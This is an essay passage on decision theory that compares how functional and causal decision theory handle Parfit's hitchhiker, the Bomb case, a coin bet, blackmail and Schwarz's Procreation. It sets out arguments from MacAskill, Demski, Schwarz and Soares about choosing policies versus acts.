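Defenders of FDT can point out that paying in Parfit's hitchhiker also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. Once in the city, the hitchhiker knows exactly where she is and what paying will cost. Anyone who thinks she should pay must therefore reject the principle, at least as MacAskill states it.

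A MIRI employee who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* gave another counterexample to Guaranteed Payoffs. A good predictor offers you an unenforceable bet on a fair coin, her $2 against your $1. If you call the toss correctly, she pays you only if she predicted that you would have paid after losing. You call heads and it lands tails. Guaranteed Payoffs implies that you should keep your dollar. But people who would pay after losing gain an average of 50 cents per bet, since they win $2 half the time and lose $1 half the time, while people who would refuse to pay never win anything.

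He also compared the Bomb objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. Demski, commenting on MacAskill's post, compared it to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one, loses, and complains that the bet no longer looks rational. These comparisons miss the difficulty, which is that the agent in front of the bomb knows what will happen and can still take the other box, while the passengers didn't know the plane would crash and the gambler can't take back his bet. The coin bet is a better reply, because the loser can still walk away and many people feel she shouldn't. Its author admitted that the case for looking beyond what your act affects hadn't been as compelling as he would like.

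Demski's more principled answer is that a decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do under that whole procedure. In Bomb, the procedure includes a predictor who almost never makes mistakes, so an agent whose policy is to take Left will almost certainly never see a bomb. By this standard, the best policy has the highest expected value under the probabilities that define the problem.

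MacAskill objects that those probabilities may be out of date. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and found you prefer hummus. He says your old probabilities favour avocado, yet you should plainly have hummus. Demski replies that a policy can take your discovery into account. "Eat whichever I turn out to like" does better by the old probabilities than "eat avocado whatever I find out". Demski is right about the sandwich, because choosing a policy normally gives the same result as updating on what you learn. The results differ only when someone's behaviour depends on what you would do after learning something else.

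### Plans that pay and plans that have failed

The cases in which they differ are not all alike. The table compares what an agent gets by keeping to the policy with what agents with the opposite policy usually get.

| Case | What she sees | If she keeps to the policy | What people with the opposite policy usually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | The city | Lives, and loses $1,000 | Death in the desert |
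| Transparent boxes | A full box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Toxin | A million in her account | Keeps it, and is ill for a day | Nothing |
| Coin bet | A lost toss | Loses $1 | No gain or loss |
| Mechanical Blackmail | A letter | Loses $1,000,000 | Loses $1,000 |
| Bomb | A bomb | Death | Loses $100 |

The hitchhiker, the one-boxer and the toxin drinker each give up a small part of what their policy has gained them. The other three agents' policies would have helped them if events had gone differently, but as things turned out, these agents take a loss and get nothing in return.

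Gauthier's limit separates the two groups. Under it, the agent pays the driver and leaves the $1,000, but also pays the blackmailer and walks away from the bomb. This fits many people's intuitions better than either CDT or FDT does. But a predictor can foresee the limit too. A blackmailer who knows that the agent will give in once the letter arrives will send her one, and nobody who can predict her choices will offer her the coin bet. She therefore loses some of the benefits of keeping to a policy, though she may reasonably think that losing a few favourable bets is better than burning to death.

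MacAskill prefers to assess the act separately from the person. Under what he calls global CDT, we judge acts, characters and rules alike by their causal effects. It can then be right to become someone who pays drivers and resists blackmailers, even though the act of paying the driver is wrong. He denies that this makes anything both rational and irrational, because the disposition and the act are different things. In his own case, if you could have chosen your character before the predictor ran her simulation, it would have been right under global CDT to become a person who takes Left. MacAskill can accept this and still say that such a person acts wrongly by taking Left when she sees the bomb. Demski thinks the levels should fit together, so that the best procedure follows the best policy and the best policy takes the best acts.

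### An observation nobody can fail to make

In Schwarz's Procreation, a man will be miserable if he has children. He knows that he exists, and he could not have failed to learn this. FDT recommends that he act as though his existence were still in doubt, because his father may have used the same decision function.

The strength of the recommendation depends on the probability, s, that his father's choice depended on the same output as his. Assume that he would have been born anyway if it didn't, and that a happy life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 60 and never existing 0. An output of "no children" is then worth (1 − s) × 100, and an output of "children" is worth 60, so he should have children if s is above 40%.

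A reader of Schwarz's post defended FDT in 2022 by arguing that the comparison with CDT is unfair, because a CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one while an FDT agent chooses between a bad life and none. Another reader argued that the father can't have faced the son's choice, because the father's own existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz replied that the son only needs *reason to believe* that his father faced the same choice.

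That reply seems enough to keep the case coherent, since people can be wrong about their parents. It also makes the case less damaging to FDT, because an FDT agent who investigated might conclude that s was small. But if s were large, the agent would be giving up a happy life to secure a birth that has already happened. The case would then be much like Bomb, except that the agent would end up miserable rather than dead.

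### Seeing the prediction as a separate question

Soares answers some of this unease by describing what a predictor does. To decide whether to send a blackmail letter, the predictor has to imagine the agent holding one. If the imagined agent refuses, the real agent never gets a letter. In the exchange MIRI published, Soares says that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". The refusal happens only in the predictor's reasoning, but it still prevents the letter from being sent.

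Some defenders go further and suggest that when you find yourself holding a letter, you may be only the imagined agent. Schwarz rejects this because he is sure that he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. Soares's description also fits a perfect predictor best. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, some real people hold letters and need a different reason to refuse.

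Even so, choosing by policy extends the earlier intuitions about predictors and twins. Those intuitions link the agent's choice to a forecast, or to another person's choice, that she doesn't yet know. Choosing by policy also links her choice to forecasts whose results she can see. Her "twin" is now a version of herself who exists only in the predictor's mind, perhaps looking at something that will never happen.

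Logical decision theorists generally accept that agents should keep to their policies after seeing the outcome. Dai built his theory on this idea, Demski defends it as the clearest statement of what these theories are for, and Soares says he has committed himself to acting this way, even in some problems that began in his past. Yudkowsky and Soares, who also prefer to choose whole policies, think this differs from choosing one output at a time only in some problems with several agents. Suppose one copy of an agent sees the number 1, another sees 2, and they win a prize only if they press different buttons. An agent who considers each number separately has no reason to favour either button until she knows what her copy will do, but one who chooses a policy can settle on "left for 1, right for 2" and win.

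But an agent can hold the other two intuitions without accepting the extension. She can think that a forecast depends on her reasoning, take one box when its contents are hidden, and cooperate with her twin, while still treating what she has seen as settled. She would then take both boxes when she could see the million, and she would refuse the box with the bomb. She would also have trouble getting a lift out of the desert, because a driver could predict that she wouldn't pay once she reached town.
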